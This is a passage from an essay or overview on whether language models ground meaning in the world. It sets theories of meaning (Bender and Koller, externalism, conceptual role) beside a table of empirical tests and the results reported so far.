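- Bender and Koller tie meaning to intentions, and behavior is evidence of intentions only for someone who already accepts that the system could have them.
- On the externalist view, the two speakers on Earth and Twin Earth behave identically but refer to different liquids.
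- If understanding requires a living body, biologists can check whether a system is alive without asking it anything.

Conceptual role theories are much easier to test, because they imply that a system that draws all the right conclusions about "two" has most of the meaning of "two". Researchers can then intervene on the system's internals to check whether it reaches those conclusions in the right way.

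The rain gauge experiments bear most directly on the sensing claim because they test whether the answers change with the world. For the substitute claim, the questions about bodies and objects matter more, since the evidence has to show that reading can substitute for experience. Robots bear on the substitute claim only when the model starts with text alone or, as in Artificial Analysis's design, has to carry its experience forward as text.

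| Test | Bears on | What a pass would show | What a failure would show | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French's bodily questions | Substitute claim | Reading can replace trying | The system lacks that body part or a description of it | No controlled trial published |
| New uses for objects | Substitute claim | Text conveys what objects can do | A gap in the text, or in how the model uses it | GPT-4o close to people on choosing objects; models much weaker on parts and properties |
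| Total Turing Test | Neither, since it requires a robot | Grounding in Harnad's sense | Possibly only slow or clumsy control | Far from passed; robot control improving fast |
| Change the world and let the page update | Sensing claim | Answers track things through the Web | No live link to them | Offline models must fail; a program reading a live sensor page should pass |
| Falsify the page but leave other evidence | Sensing claim | The system uses text as evidence about things | It only reports the text | Related robot test: 15% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 3% for Opus 4.7 |
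| Change internal states | Substitute claim, in part | The model uses the representation | The information is unused, or the method missed it | Passed for Othello boards and for US states |
| Action-sentence effect in people | The human yardstick | Reading prepares the body to act | This sign of embodiment is unreliable | No effect in 18 laboratories |
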